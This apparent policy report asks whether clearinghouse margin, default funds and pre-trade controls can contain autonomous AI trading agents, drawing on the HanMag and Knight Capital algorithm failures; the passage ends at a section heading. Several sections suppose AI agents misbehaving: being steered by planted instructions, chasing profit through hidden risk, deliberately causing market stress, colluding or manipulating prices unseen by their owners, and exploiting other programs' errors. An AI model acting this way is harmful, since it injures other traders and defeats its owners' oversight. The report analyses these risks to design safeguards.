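# Can clearinghouse margin and collateral rules contain autonomous AI trading agents?

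## How a clearinghouse limits losses, and what an AI trading agent is

A clearinghouse, or central counterparty (CCP), is a firm that guarantees trades in a financial market by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Clearinghouses handle nearly all trading in futures and listed options and much of the trading in interest rate swaps. They protect themselves by taking collateral when a trader opens a position, collecting payment for losses at least once a day, and keeping a shared fund for default losses that the collateral does not cover.

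An AI trading agent is an AI system that decides on trades and places orders without a human approving each one. Such an agent could malfunction or pursue a goal its owner did not intend. The clearinghouse's collateral would then help protect everyone else from the agent's losses. How much it would help depends on the kind of damage, because collateral directly covers only money that a trader owes and cannot pay.

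### One futures trade, from order to default

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose one trading firm buys $100 million of stock-index futures and another sells them. The exchange's computer matches the two orders, which traders call execution. If nothing else happened, each firm would depend on a stranger's ability to pay until the contract ended.

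Novation removes that dependence by replacing the contract with two new ones. The clearinghouse sells to the buyer in one and buys from the seller in the other. *CME Clearing Risk Management and Financial Safeguards*, a guide from about 2018 by CME Group, which owns Chicago's big futures exchanges, describes the result as a matched book. The clearinghouse gains on one contract whatever it loses on the other, so it has no stake in the direction of prices and loses money only if one side stops paying.

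Only clearing members deal directly with the clearinghouse. To keep the example simple, the buyer is a clearing member trading with its own money.

At each settlement, the clearinghouse compares the latest futures price with the previous one and moves the difference from losers to winners. If the price falls 1% on the first day, the buyer pays $1 million to the clearinghouse, which passes it to the seller. These payments are called variation margin. According to the guide, CME Group settles futures twice a day and cleared swaps once a day, and has the right to add settlements when markets are unstable. A buyer that keeps paying never builds up a debt to the clearinghouse, so even if the futures fell 20% in a month and the buyer lost $20 million, the clearinghouse would lose nothing.

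The clearinghouse is exposed to losses after the buyer's last payment. If the buyer defaults, the clearinghouse still owes the seller its gains and must take over the buyer's $100 million position. It then has to sell or hedge that position, and the price may keep falling in the meantime. Initial margin is the collateral it holds against this loss. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) describes initial margin as cover for possible changes in a position's value over the close-out period if the participant defaults.

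The close-out period (formally, the margin period of risk) is the time a clearinghouse assumes will pass between its last collection of margin from a defaulter and the completed sale or hedging of the defaulter's positions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2012), which sets technical rules for clearinghouses, a clearinghouse estimates the longest time that could pass between that last collection and the declaration of default. It then adds the time it needs to plan and carry out the sale or hedge, given the size of the position and how easily it trades.

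A simple formula shows how the pieces fit together:

initial margin = position × daily volatility × confidence multiplier × √(close-out period in days)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, measured as a standard deviation. The confidence multiplier sets how rare a loss the margin should cover. If price changes follow the bell curve, a multiplier of 2.33 gives 99% confidence, meaning that losses exceed the margin in one close-out period out of a hundred. The formula uses a square root because independent daily moves partly cancel out, so two days carry about 1.41 times the risk of one.

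With daily volatility of 1.5% and a close-out period of two days, the buyer must post:

$100 million × 0.015 × 2.33 × √2 ≈ $4.94 million

The result depends heavily on the assumed time. Under the regulation as it stood in UK law in April 2024, the minimum for exchange-traded products is 99% confidence and two business days, or one day for some client accounts that the clearinghouse monitors almost continuously. For over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which two firms negotiate privately, the minimum is usually 99.5% and five days. At that OTC minimum, the same position with the same volatility would need about $8.64 million. At 99% and one day, the minimum period CME Group gave for futures in its guide, it would need about $3.50 million.

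Volatility matters just as much. If it doubles to 3%, the formula doubles the two-day margin to $9.89 million, so the clearinghouse asks for more money just as prices begin to swing more widely. Regulators call this procyclicality. To reduce it, the European Commission required clearinghouses to adopt at least one of several measures, such as a 25% buffer on top of calculated margin that they may draw down while requirements rise. Real margin models are more complex than the formula but depend on the same quantities.

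Suppose the buyer makes its last payment on Monday evening and then defaults. By the time the clearinghouse has sold the futures, the price has fallen 7%. The loss is $7 million, and the initial margin covers $4.94 million of it, leaving a shortfall of $2.06 million. On the bell curve, a fall this large should happen about once in 2,000 two-day periods. Such falls are more common in real markets, which is one reason clearinghouses hold other resources to cover losses that exceed the margin.

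The $4.94 million the clearinghouse collected covers only the position it saw at the last collection. If an automated trading program doubles that position an hour later, nobody yet holds collateral for the added risk. The Options Clearing Corporation, the clearinghouse for US listed options, moved to narrow this gap in 2025.

### Where the remaining loss goes

The default waterfall is the fixed order in which a clearinghouse uses resources to cover the loss from a member's default. It first uses the defaulter's initial margin, then the defaulter's contribution to the default fund, which all clearing members pay into to cover losses beyond a defaulter's own collateral. Next it uses a slice of its own capital, and then the contributions of the members that did not default. Suppose the defaulter had put $0.5 million into the fund and the clearinghouse has set aside another $0.5 million of its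 own capital.

| Resource | Pays | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's initial margin | $4.94m | $2.06m |
| Defaulter's default fund contribution | $0.50m | $1.56m |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | $0.50m | $1.06m |
| Other members' default fund contributions | $1.06m | $0 |

The other members lose $1.06 million on a trade in which they had no part. A default fund is designed to spread a loss that might bankrupt one firm over many firms that can bear it. The clearinghouse loses its own money before theirs so that it has a reason to set margins high enough.

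The layers are far bigger at a large clearinghouse. CME Group now puts up $100 million of its own money for its main products, chiefly futures and options, and $150 million for interest rate swaps. It keeps the two waterfalls separate, and it reports that the defaulter's own resources have covered the losses in every past default. That is a good record, but it comes from one operator's past defaults and is limited evidence about a kind of trader that has hardly existed until now.

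The usual standard for sizing the shared layers is Cover 2, which requires prefunded resources (money the clearinghouse already holds) to withstand the default of the two members with the largest exposures in extreme but plausible conditions. Clearinghouses choose those conditions, within limits. The European Commission told them to draw on extreme price movements from the past 30 years, or as far back as reliable data exist, and on possible future scenarios. The 30-year record contains no market in which AI agents did much of the trading, so only the future scenarios can include one. Covering two members may also not be enough if many firms run similar agents that fail together.

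When the prefunded money runs out, the clearinghouse turns to its recovery tools. Berndsen's *On the recovery tools of a central counterparty* identifies two that are generally available. The first is assessments, or cash calls, which require the surviving members to pay in more money, up to a limit. At CME Group, a member's liability can reach 550% of its fund requirement when several members default. The second is variation margin gains haircutting, in which the clearinghouse still collects in full from traders who are losing but pays traders who are winning only part of their gains. If it cut gains by 20%, the seller in the example would receive $5.6 million of its $7 million.

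Berndsen finds that these two tools can generally absorb an entire default loss, as long as regulators do not intervene. If they fall short, some clearinghouses can use contract tear-up, which means cancelling the defaulter's contracts and the matching contracts of other traders at a price the clearinghouse sets. This rebalances the clearinghouse's books, but traders who relied on those contracts for protection lose it, probably when they need it most. The order of the last steps varies. *CCP Lines of Defence*, by the clearinghouses' trade association CCP Global, puts the rest of the clearinghouse's equity last, after assessments.

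The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and two groups of standard-setters have tested how often a clearinghouse might need these tools. They applied scenarios well beyond "extreme but plausible" to seven clearinghouses with 15 clearing services between them. Seven services absorbed the losses without any recovery tool. Six needed cash calls, and the other two used up their cash calls and also had to cut the gains of traders who had bet correctly. All 15 services covered their losses in full. The scenarios were deliberately harsh, so the results are not a forecast.

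### Collateral, clients and trades outside the system

Members can post cash or assets such as government bonds as initial margin. Because the price of these assets can fall, clearinghouses apply a haircut, which is a discount on the collateral's market value. With a haircut of 5%, a member that owes $4.94 million must post bonds worth $5.2 million. CME Group accepts only assets with little credit, market or liquidity risk, revalues them at least daily, and sets the haircuts with stressed markets in mind. It also limits how much of some assets a member may post. The clearinghouse still has to turn bonds into cash quickly after a default, so CME arranged a line of credit with a group of banks to provide cash until the bonds are sold.

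The rules for variation margin are stricter, because a clearinghouse must usually pay the winners in cash on the same day. A firm can therefore own plenty of assets and still default because it cannot raise cash by the deadline. An agent could cause such a default if it manages a large position without considering how much cash its owner has.

Most hedge funds and trading firms are not clearing members, so they trade as clients of one. CME Group's rules require every participant to have a clearing member that takes financial responsibility for its trades. The member must collect at least the clearinghouse's minimum margin from each client, and it may ask for more, since it knows the client's finances better than the clearinghouse does.

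Suppose the $100 million buyer had been a client. The $7 million loss would first use up the client's $4.94 million of margin, and the clearing member would owe the remaining $2.06 million. If the member paid, there would be no default at the clearinghouse, which would not draw on its waterfall. The clearing member, usually a bank or a broker, is therefore the firm with the most to lose from a client's runaway agent, and it has good reason to check what its clients run. If the member can't cover the loss, the clearinghouse and the other members bear the rest. The clearinghouse then tries to move the member's clients that have not defaulted, with their collateral, to another member.

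Some trades never reach a clearinghouse, including custom derivatives too unusual to price every day, spot currency deals between banks, and the contracts for difference that retail brokers sell to their customers. Many crypto exchanges also operate without an independent clearinghouse and hold and liquidate traders' collateral themselves. For larger users of uncleared derivatives, the international standards in BIS's *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* call for the two parties to exchange margin directly. These trades are backed by collateral, but they have no default fund and no central firm that sees everyone's positions. If an agent moved its business there, a clearinghouse's waterfall would not cover losses from those trades.

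### Controls that act before margin does

Margin deals with positions that already exist. Exchanges and brokers also have controls that act on orders, or on the market as a whole.

A pre-trade control is a limit on size, price, exposure or order rate that a computer checks before an order reaches the market. Trading firms run their own, and clearing members set further limits for their clients. A kill switch cancels a trader's orders and blocks new ones. The trading firm or its clearing member activates it, often with a tool the exchange provides. A circuit breaker, operated by the exchange, pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far or too fast.

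CME Group requires clearing members to set credit limits for their customers. Members choose the limits, and CME reviews them. When a customer breaches a limit, CME's system can send a warning, cancel the customer's waiting orders, or block every new order that would not reduce risk. Separately, CME's exchange rejects orders at obviously wrong prices and can pause trading in a single futures contract for a few seconds when its price moves unusually fast.

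These tools also have gaps. A limit doesn't help if it is set too high, and a kill switch stops the trading but leaves the position open. If an agent has bought $100 million of futures, those futures remain after someone presses the switch, and a person must decide what to do with them while the price moves. From then on, the firm relies on margin again.

### What counts as an AI trading agent

Computers have traded for decades, and the programs called "algorithms" often have little in common. Their differences affect how a program can fail and whether anyone can foresee the failure.

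A fixed algorithm follows rules that a person wrote, such as "sell 1,000 contracts if the price drops 1% below its ten-minute average." Some of the best-documented trading disasters involved programs of this sort, but an engineer can read the rules afterwards and find the fault. This report does not count fixed algorithms as AI trading agents. It uses their failures as evidence by analogy, because they show what happens to margin and markets when a machine makes faulty trades at high speed.

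A learning algorithm derives its trading rule from data, or by trial and error with a numerical reward such as profit, instead of following one written by a person. Its owner chooses the data and the reward but may not be able to explain why it bought a particular contract. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that neural networks, a common type of learning algorithm, can behave unexpectedly in markets unlike those in their training data. It added that unconstrained models could cause a firm substantial losses in positions that its own risk managers do not understand.

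A language-model agent runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It takes instructions in ordinary words, reads news and prices, and uses software tools to place orders. It can plan a series of steps and change the plan halfway. That flexibility is useful, but it also means a vague instruction can lead to trades nobody foresaw, or an outsider may steer the agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The Bank uses the broader term "agentic AI" for systems that act autonomously toward specified goals, use tools, learn from feedback and adapt to changing surroundings.

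In April 2025 the Bank of England found that trading firms and hedge funds mostly used AI to predict prices, within rule-based systems that kept a person involved. Fully autonomous trading models did not yet seem to be widely used. In the Bank's 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures cover AI uses across finance, from fraud checks to lending.

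That picture quickly became outdated. By April 2026, the Bank of England and its supervisory arm were warning that firms were deploying AI in trading and credit assessment (Jakubowski, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*, 2026). Later that month, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told members of Parliament that the Bank was working with its foreign counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). One focus is herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. There is no public count of how much money such agents control, so claims about the size of the risk are partly guesswork.

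A trading program of any type can go wrong in two ways. It can malfunction, which means it fails to do what its designers built it to do, for example by misreading a price feed or sending the same order a thousand times. It can also have a misaligned objective, which means it works as built but its goal is the problem. A firm that rewards an agent for monthly profit may get an agent that takes huge hidden risks, because those risks are profitable in most months. The goal can also suit the owner and still harm everyone else.

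Margin does not distinguish between causes of loss. A $7 million loss costs the clearinghouse $7 million whether a typing error or a bad incentive caused it. But the two failures tend to look different to the clearinghouse. A malfunctioning program usually loses money, because it trades for no good reason and pays costs on every trade. Missed payments then reveal the problem, late but reliably. An agent that pursues profit by harmful means may never miss a payment. There are exceptions, since a faulty program can get lucky and a harmful one can misjudge the market, but this pattern is the main reason to sort failures by harm as well as by cause.

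### Three kinds of damage

Clearinghouses exist to contain the harm from unpaid debts. An agent can cause such a debt when it builds up a position, the price moves against it, and the agent's owner cannot pay. In the worked example, the loss exceeded the defaulter's initial margin by $2.06 million, all of which can be traced down the waterfall. We can judge whether the defences worked by how far down the loss went and who paid.

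An agent can disrupt prices without leaving any debt unpaid. Suppose an agent sells $100 million of futures within a minute, when there are few buyers, and the price drops 7% before recovering. The agent's owner promptly pays the loss on the sales, so the clearinghouse loses nothing. But other people sold at the bottom of the drop, some because they had standing orders to sell if the price fell, and others because the low price triggered margin calls and they had to raise cash. The Bank of England worries that AI-driven traders with similar positions might all sell in a crisis and make a fire sale worse. Margin would protect the clearinghouse if one of those traders defaulted, but calls for more margin would also push traders to sell.

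An agent can also profit from the harm it causes. Suppose it sells futures it does not own, betting that the price will fall. It then makes the price fall, perhaps with a burst of further sales that frightens others into selling, and buys back at the lower price. The clearinghouse collects variation margin from the victims and pays it to the agent on time. The Bank of England describes a version of this in which a model learns that market stress raises its profits and acts to make stress more likely. The Bank also warns that models might collude or manipulate prices without any manager intending it or even knowing. Laws against market abuse apply to such conduct. Of the clearinghouse's tools for sharing out a loss, only cuts to gains and contract tear-up would take anything from a trader who is winning, and the clearinghouse uses them only after a default has exhausted nearly everything else.

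Initial margin limits the size of such a scheme. If the margin is $4.94 million for each $100 million of futures, an agent with $50 million of collateral can hold a position of at most about $1 billion. A position of that size may hardly move the price in the most heavily traded futures, but it could be more than enough to move it in a thin market.

A single event can do more than one kind of damage, and the losses may fall on someone other than the trader who caused it. If the agent's selling drives the price down and another firm cannot meet its margin call, the clearinghouse will declare that firm in default. It will then use up the firm's margin and default fund contribution, while the agent that started the fall owes nothing.

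## HanMag Securities, 2013: an algorithm error paid for by other members

HanMag Securities was a small South Korean brokerage that traded options with its own money. On 12 December 2013 its trading software lost 46.2 billion won (about $44 million), more than twice the firm's capital, in less than two and a half minutes. HanMag could not pay, so the Korea Exchange, which runs the country's derivatives market and is also its clearinghouse, used other members' money to pay the winners in full.

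The software was a fixed algorithm, so the case is only an analogy for an AI trading agent. But it is an unusually clear example of an unpaid debt, because one program caused the whole loss and there are records of who paid for it.

### A zero in place of 365

HanMag bought a licence for the software in March 2013, according to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. HanMag had an employee of the vendor enter the settings. The Supreme Court of Korea's *2017다227264 부당이득금* (2023), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, describes what happened next.

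Before the market opened on 12 December, the vendor's employee had to enter a value for calculating interest, which affects what an option is worth. The employee typed "remaining days/0" instead of "remaining days/365", the share of a year left until the option expires.

The software normally worked in two steps. It first used interest rates, the share index level and other data to set the highest price at which it would buy and the lowest at which it would sell, a range HanMag's side called the "box". It then looked at the latest trades and the best prices other traders were offering, and placed an order if a trade inside the box looked profitable. Division by zero has no finite answer, so the software never set the box that morning. It kept placing orders in response to other traders' prices, with no limit on what it would pay or accept.

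The account of the box comes from HanMag's bankruptcy trustee, though the court treated the mistyped setting as fact. Finadium's *The Korea Exchange* quotes an early press report that the software instead sent its orders in the wrong direction, but the court record is better evidence.

HanMag was trading options on the KOSPI 200, an index of large Korean companies. Asia Business Daily gives the prices for one of them, a call option that pays off if the index ends above 225 points. Just after the opening, a trader could sell this option for 32.5 points or buy it for 34.55. HanMag's software placed orders to sell it at 0.51, 98% less than the available price, or buy it at 62.65, 81% more than the available price.

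The software made about 39,000 losing trades in 2 minutes and 23 seconds, Sang Uk Park of the Korea Exchange told a conference covered by PostTrade 360 (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Finger Slip Causes Hundreds of Trillions to Vanish* reports that there were about 37,900 trades and that the software stopped when an employee unplugged the computer. HanMag's own figure was 36,100 mistaken orders. Each count works out to more than 250 trades or orders a second.

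The loss averaged about 1.2 million won (roughly $1,100) across 39,000 trades, so most of the trades must have been small. A limit on order size could have let nearly all of them through. A price check or a cap on total daily losses would have been much more likely to stop them.

The typing error set off the loss, and HanMag had no automated kill switch to stop it. Park said it was one of the few firms in the market without one. The firm had already lost part of its capital, and senior managers were encouraging traders to maximise profit at the expense of its risk policy.

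### Capital for 62 seconds

The average loss was 46.2 billion won divided by 143 seconds, or about 323 million won (some $307,000) per second. HanMag had about 20 billion won of equity, or roughly $19 million, according to the Financial Times' *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*. At a constant rate, that money would have lasted:

20 billion won ÷ 323 million won per second ≈ 62 seconds

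The software ran for another 81 seconds after that point. The rate surely varied, but the average is good enough to compare with margin calls, which work on a very different timescale.

HanMag's payment was due at 4 p.m. the following day. Finadium explains that Korean brokers had to collect margin from clients in advance and send it to the exchange on the day of the trade, but margin on trades a firm made with its own money was due a day later. The exchange therefore had no right to any margin for the faulty trades until long after they were over.

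Faster margin calls would not have solved this. CME Group settles futures twice a day, which would have been hours too late. Even a one-hour payment deadline would have been 58 times as long as HanMag's capital lasted.

Ordinary initial margin would not have accounted for the loss either, because the formula in the previous section has no term for overpaying. When HanMag paid 62.65 points for an option on sale at 34.55, it lost 28.1 points immediately, without any move in the market.

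Collateral can stop a runaway program if the exchange checks it before accepting each trade, because the exchange will reject the program's orders once the collateral runs out. After the default, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for the derivatives industry, proposed something similar in a letter to the Korea Exchange, *Review of clearing house risk management procedures* (2014). The letter called for automated limits on each member's risk and for the power to reject trades that would breach them. It also suggested that the exchange demand initial margin immediately when a member was likely to cross a threshold. ISDA added that manual checks would be too slow, and the HanMag case supports this, since it was over in 143 seconds.

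### The bill goes to the other members

HanMag asked the exchange to hold back settlement because the trades were a mistake. The exchange refused and paid the winners the next day.

It is less clear whether HanMag also asked the exchange to cancel the trades. An exchange official told the Financial Times that the firm had applied to cancel only one order, which had lost 550 million won. The exchange required a loss of at least 1 billion won, which HanMag's total losses would have passed in just over three seconds. The official guessed that the firm had "internal reasons" for not applying to cancel the rest, and HanMag declined to comment. An application might have failed anyway, because the firms on the other side of the trades also had to agree.

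The exchange had a strong reason to pay on time because novation obliged it to pay the winners whether or not HanMag paid. Korea Exchange's *Procedures for Handling Settlement Defaults in Securities and Derivatives Markets* confirms this duty and lets the exchange recover the money from the defaulter. If the exchange could withhold payment whenever a loser had made an honest mistake, every winner would have to worry about whether the loser had traded by mistake.

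HanMag owed 58.4 billion won, including margin for its clients, but paid 1.4 billion. After using HanMag's deposits, the exchange drew on its default fund, the Joint Compensation Fund. Finadium puts the fund at 200 billion won, or about $190 million.

The best measure of the other members' loss is the 41.1 billion won (about $39 million) that the exchange later claimed from HanMag's estate, because that figure excludes HanMag's own contribution to the fund. Finadium puts the members' loss at $45 million, which is closer to HanMag's entire trading loss. Four foreign firms that had no part in HanMag's error (Newedge, Morgan Stanley, JP Morgan and Credit Suisse) bore about $10 million of the members' loss.

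The exchange paid nothing, as the trade magazine *Risk* reported in *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*. It had about 405 billion won of its own capital and reserves available, nearly ten times the members' loss. But its rules required the members' fund to be used up first, and the loss took about a fifth of that fund.

The exchange recovered little of the money. A court declared HanMag bankrupt in February 2015, and the proceedings closed in October 2025. BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that the estate had 3.4 billion won to distribute against debts of 43.5 billion. The exchange received all 3.4 billion, about 8% of its claim. Other creditors, including staff with unpaid wages, received nothing.

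The system worked as a guarantee, since the winners got their money on time and the loss fell on firms that could bear it. But nothing in the margin system slowed the software down, so the size of the loss depended on how quickly a person pulled the plug. A default fund of fixed size gives less protection when losses can grow this fast. At the same average rate, the loss would have equalled the whole members' fund in a little over ten minutes, and Knight Capital's faulty router, the subject of the next section, ran for 45 minutes. The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, because losses could continue at that rate only while other traders had matching orders in the market.

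### Why the trades stood

Most of the firms that profited gave the money back, but Cassia Capital, a Singapore hedge fund, did not. It had made about 36 billion won, equal to 78% of HanMag's loss. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee, the Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation, sued for an initial 10 billion won of that sum. The case reached the Supreme Court in 2017 and ended on 27 April 2023, more than nine years after the trades.

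Article 109 of Korea's Civil Act lets someone cancel a contract made by mistake if the mistake concerns an important part of the contract, unless it came from gross negligence. The courts allow even a grossly negligent party to cancel if the other side knew about the mistake and exploited it. The trustee therefore had to show either that HanMag had not been grossly negligent or that Cassia had knowingly exploited the error.

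HanMag failed on both. Gross negligence in Korean law means a marked lack of the care normally expected of someone in the same occupation. As a licensed financial firm, HanMag had a duty to check its orders before they entered the market. The law also allowed it to delegate order pricing only to another licensed dealer, but it had let a software vendor's employee enter numbers that could affect its prices. The Supreme Court of Korea agreed with the lower court that this was gross negligence.

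According to Asia Business Daily, the trustee supported its claim of exploitation by arguing that Cassia had placed four orders at every price level, and about 100 orders at prices so low that no sensible trader would have accepted them. The trustee called these "predatory orders", placed to catch somebody's error.

The Supreme Court held that an odd price does not by itself prove the other side knew of a mistake. Judges must also consider how the market sets prices, trading conditions and customs at the time, trading volume, how the parties traded, and who placed their orders first. A court official told Asia Business Daily that this was the first ruling to set a standard for judging whether a party exploited a mistake in derivatives trading.

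The timing of its orders helped Cassia's case a great deal. Cassia had placed many of them before the market opened, so they could not have been a response to HanMag's. The later ones appeared to come from trading software similar to HanMag's. Cassia had quoted in the same way for some time before and after that day, and said its strategy was meant to limit losses from sudden price swings. Many of the disputed trades were also priced near the option's expected value, which made it hard to blame them on the error.

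As a fallback, the trustee argued that the trades were void because HanMag had not meant what its orders said, and Cassia knew or could have known it. The courts rejected this too. The rule behind the argument applies to people who realise that their words differ from their intentions, and HanMag had not realised anything was wrong when the orders went out.

On the same day, the court upheld the exchange's claim for 41.1 billion won and rejected the trustee's counterclaim for 6 billion won over the exchange's allegedly negligent supervision.

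The outcome favours traders who routinely leave orders at extreme prices, because they can profit from another firm's malfunction without knowing about it. An AI trading agent could learn the same strategy by trial and error. Its trades would be harder to defend if it detected a broken program during the day and changed its orders to profit from it, because the court looks at which side placed its orders first. The judges did not have to decide whether a program's detection of an error would count as its owner's knowledge. That question may matter much more if agents learn to look for each other's errors.

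### Whose money should go first

The firms that lost money over HanMag objected most to the exchange's place in the default waterfall. The exchange decided when members had to post margin and which trades to accept, but if those decisions were too lax, others paid the first 200 billion won of the resulting losses.

Putting the exchange's capital first in line for losses would have given it a reason to be strict. Korean members were badly placed to watch each other, even though their own money was at risk. ISDA's letter asked the exchange to disclose which firms belonged to each clearing service, so that members could judge the quality of the group they were insuring. Members also faced no clear limit on their liability and could not resign without the approval of the exchange's board.

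The amount a clearinghouse contributes matters, as well as when its money is used. ISDA cited a rule in Singapore that requires a clearinghouse to put in capital equal to 25% of its default fund. On a fund of 200 billion won, that would have been 50 billion, enough to cover the entire 41.1 billion without using the other members' money. ISDA has an interest here, since its members include banks that pay into such funds. But the Korea Exchange had already accepted the principle of putting some of its own capital before the members' money. By March 2014 it did so in its service for over-the-counter derivatives, though not in its much older market for listed options.

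ISDA also found a weakness in how the exchange divided the cost of the fund. The exchange based each derivatives member's contribution on average daily initial margin, so a high-speed trader that trades all day but finishes with almost no position pays little into the fund, despite the risk it creates during the day. ISDA suggested adding a charge based on trading volume. An AI agent that closes its positions every evening would also pay little under the exchange's method.

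In response to the default, the Futures Industry Association decided to review the waterfall at every clearinghouse in the world, according to *Korea trading error prompts global clearing house review*, another report in *Risk*. The Korean reform needed a change in the law, and the bill was still before parliament in June 2015 (FIA MarketVoice, 2015). Korea Exchange's *Sequence of Use of Settlement Resources* gives the current order for listed derivatives.

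| Order | In 2013 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defaulter's margin, other assets and fund contribution | Defaulter's margin, other assets and fund contribution |
| 2 | Other members' fund contributions | Part of the exchange's settlement reserve |
| 3 | Exchange's own money | Other members' fund contributions |
| 4 | | Rest of the exchange's settlement reserve |
| 5 | | Cash calls on members, up to 100% of their basic contribution |
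| 6 | | Exchange's credit lines and other assets |

The exchange funds the settlement reserve from retained profits and uses stress tests to decide how much to hold for each market. Cash calls on members are now capped, and members have two business days to pay. The new order corrects an obvious unfairness, but it is unclear whether it would have prevented the HanMag loss. An exchange with its own money at stake might have demanded margin sooner or insisted on better controls, but one case is not enough to prove that.

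### Stopping the next one

Korean regulators also looked for ways to stop faulty trades earlier. Algorithms accounted for about 40% of trading in KOSPI 200 options, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014), which appeared five weeks after the default. The plan called for stronger checks inside securities firms, limits on how far an order's price could be from that of the latest trade, and authority for the exchange to cancel trades that threatened settlement.

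The exchange now has a relief system for large errors. *한국거래소 파생상품시장의 착오거래 구제제도에 관한 설명서*, a client notice from the Korean broker Eugene Futures, explains that the exchange can correct the price of a mistaken trade if settlement would be difficult and could disrupt the market, and if the loss and the price meet set conditions. The correction may leave the trader on the other side with a worse price. The exchange normally decides within 30 minutes of that day's close, but can take one more trading day if necessary.

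The exchange can now take money back from the winners before settlement, a big change from 2013, when the loser's trustee was left to sue for it. With this power, the exchange might have reduced Cassia's profit by the following evening and spared the members' fund most of the loss. The drawback is that traders can no longer be sure a completed trade will keep its price. The London Metal Exchange's decision to cancel nickel trades in 2022 was also challenged in court.

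In December 2013 the exchange said it would have a kill switch by February, but BizHankook dates its introduction to 2016. Someone at the brokerage must still notice the problem and ask for the switch to be used, so it probably would not have been much quicker than pulling out the plug. Firms can be far slower than HanMag was. The Financial Services Commission found that when Samsung Securities issued shares to its staff by mistake in 2018, it took 37 minutes to halt trading in them after recognising the error.

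Price limits are the most promising of these reforms for a failure like HanMag's, since they work before a trade happens and do not depend on anyone noticing the error. An order to sell at 0.51 points would probably be rejected if the last trade had been near 32.5. Price limits are weaker against a program whose own trades gradually move the market price, because the permitted range moves with it. They also do not stop an agent from buying far too much at normal prices.

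## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty router that lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software spent 45 minutes making trades that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Unlike HanMag, Knight did not default. It got rid of the shares within a day, and outside investors put $400 million into the company five days after the error.

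The router was a fixed algorithm, so this case too is only an analogy for an AI trading agent. Knight was far bigger and richer than HanMag, and a rule already required it to block runaway orders.

### Old code on the eighth server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure. According to its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

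Knight's router took in customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped the router from sending more once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the eighth server had been missed.

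When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router, which kept sending orders.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The trades totaled 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have caught almost none of them.

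Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them back. The two positions nearly offset each other, so a general rise or fall in the market would have mattered little. The loss, about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion, came from the prices of individual stocks.

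Knight's own trading had helped to move those prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight probably lost much of the money by buying at prices it had pushed up, selling at prices it had pushed down, and then reversing the trades. The SEC found that some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Margin does not compensate those who got worse prices, because Knight left no debt to them unpaid.

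An AI trading agent could fail in much the same way if its order-placing software stopped reporting completed trades. The agent might keep buying because all its information showed that it had bought nothing.

### Ninety-seven emails and a screen

Knight had an early warning. From about 8:01 a.m., pre-market orders triggered 97 automated emails to staff that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards to find the fault.

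The unwanted shares collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. The positions eventually reached more than 3,000 times that amount. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw the positions building up on PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool. PMON displayed trades only after they had happened and could not block new ones. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

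Knight had a price check that stopped customers' orders from trading more than 9.5% away from the best available price. The check did not cover orders sent before the market opened for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. It would also have missed any faulty order at an ordinary market price. Knight needed limits on how much it traded, whereas price limits might have saved HanMag, whose orders were absurdly priced.

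Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the problem while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders began to activate it.

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) lists four controls that might have contained the loss: a cap on the number of orders in a given time, a kill switch, a limit on positions during the day, and a limit on losses. At Knight's average loss rate of about $10 million a minute, a $10 million loss limit would have stopped the router in about a minute. Knight had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

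The Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 people in the industry and found that two of four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading their own money, and every exchange had experienced at least one runaway program, though the sample was small. In a case that resembles Knight's, a programmer at one firm fixed the code behind a runaway algorithm, and the fix introduced a bug that caused a second one.

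### The loss came before the margin deadline

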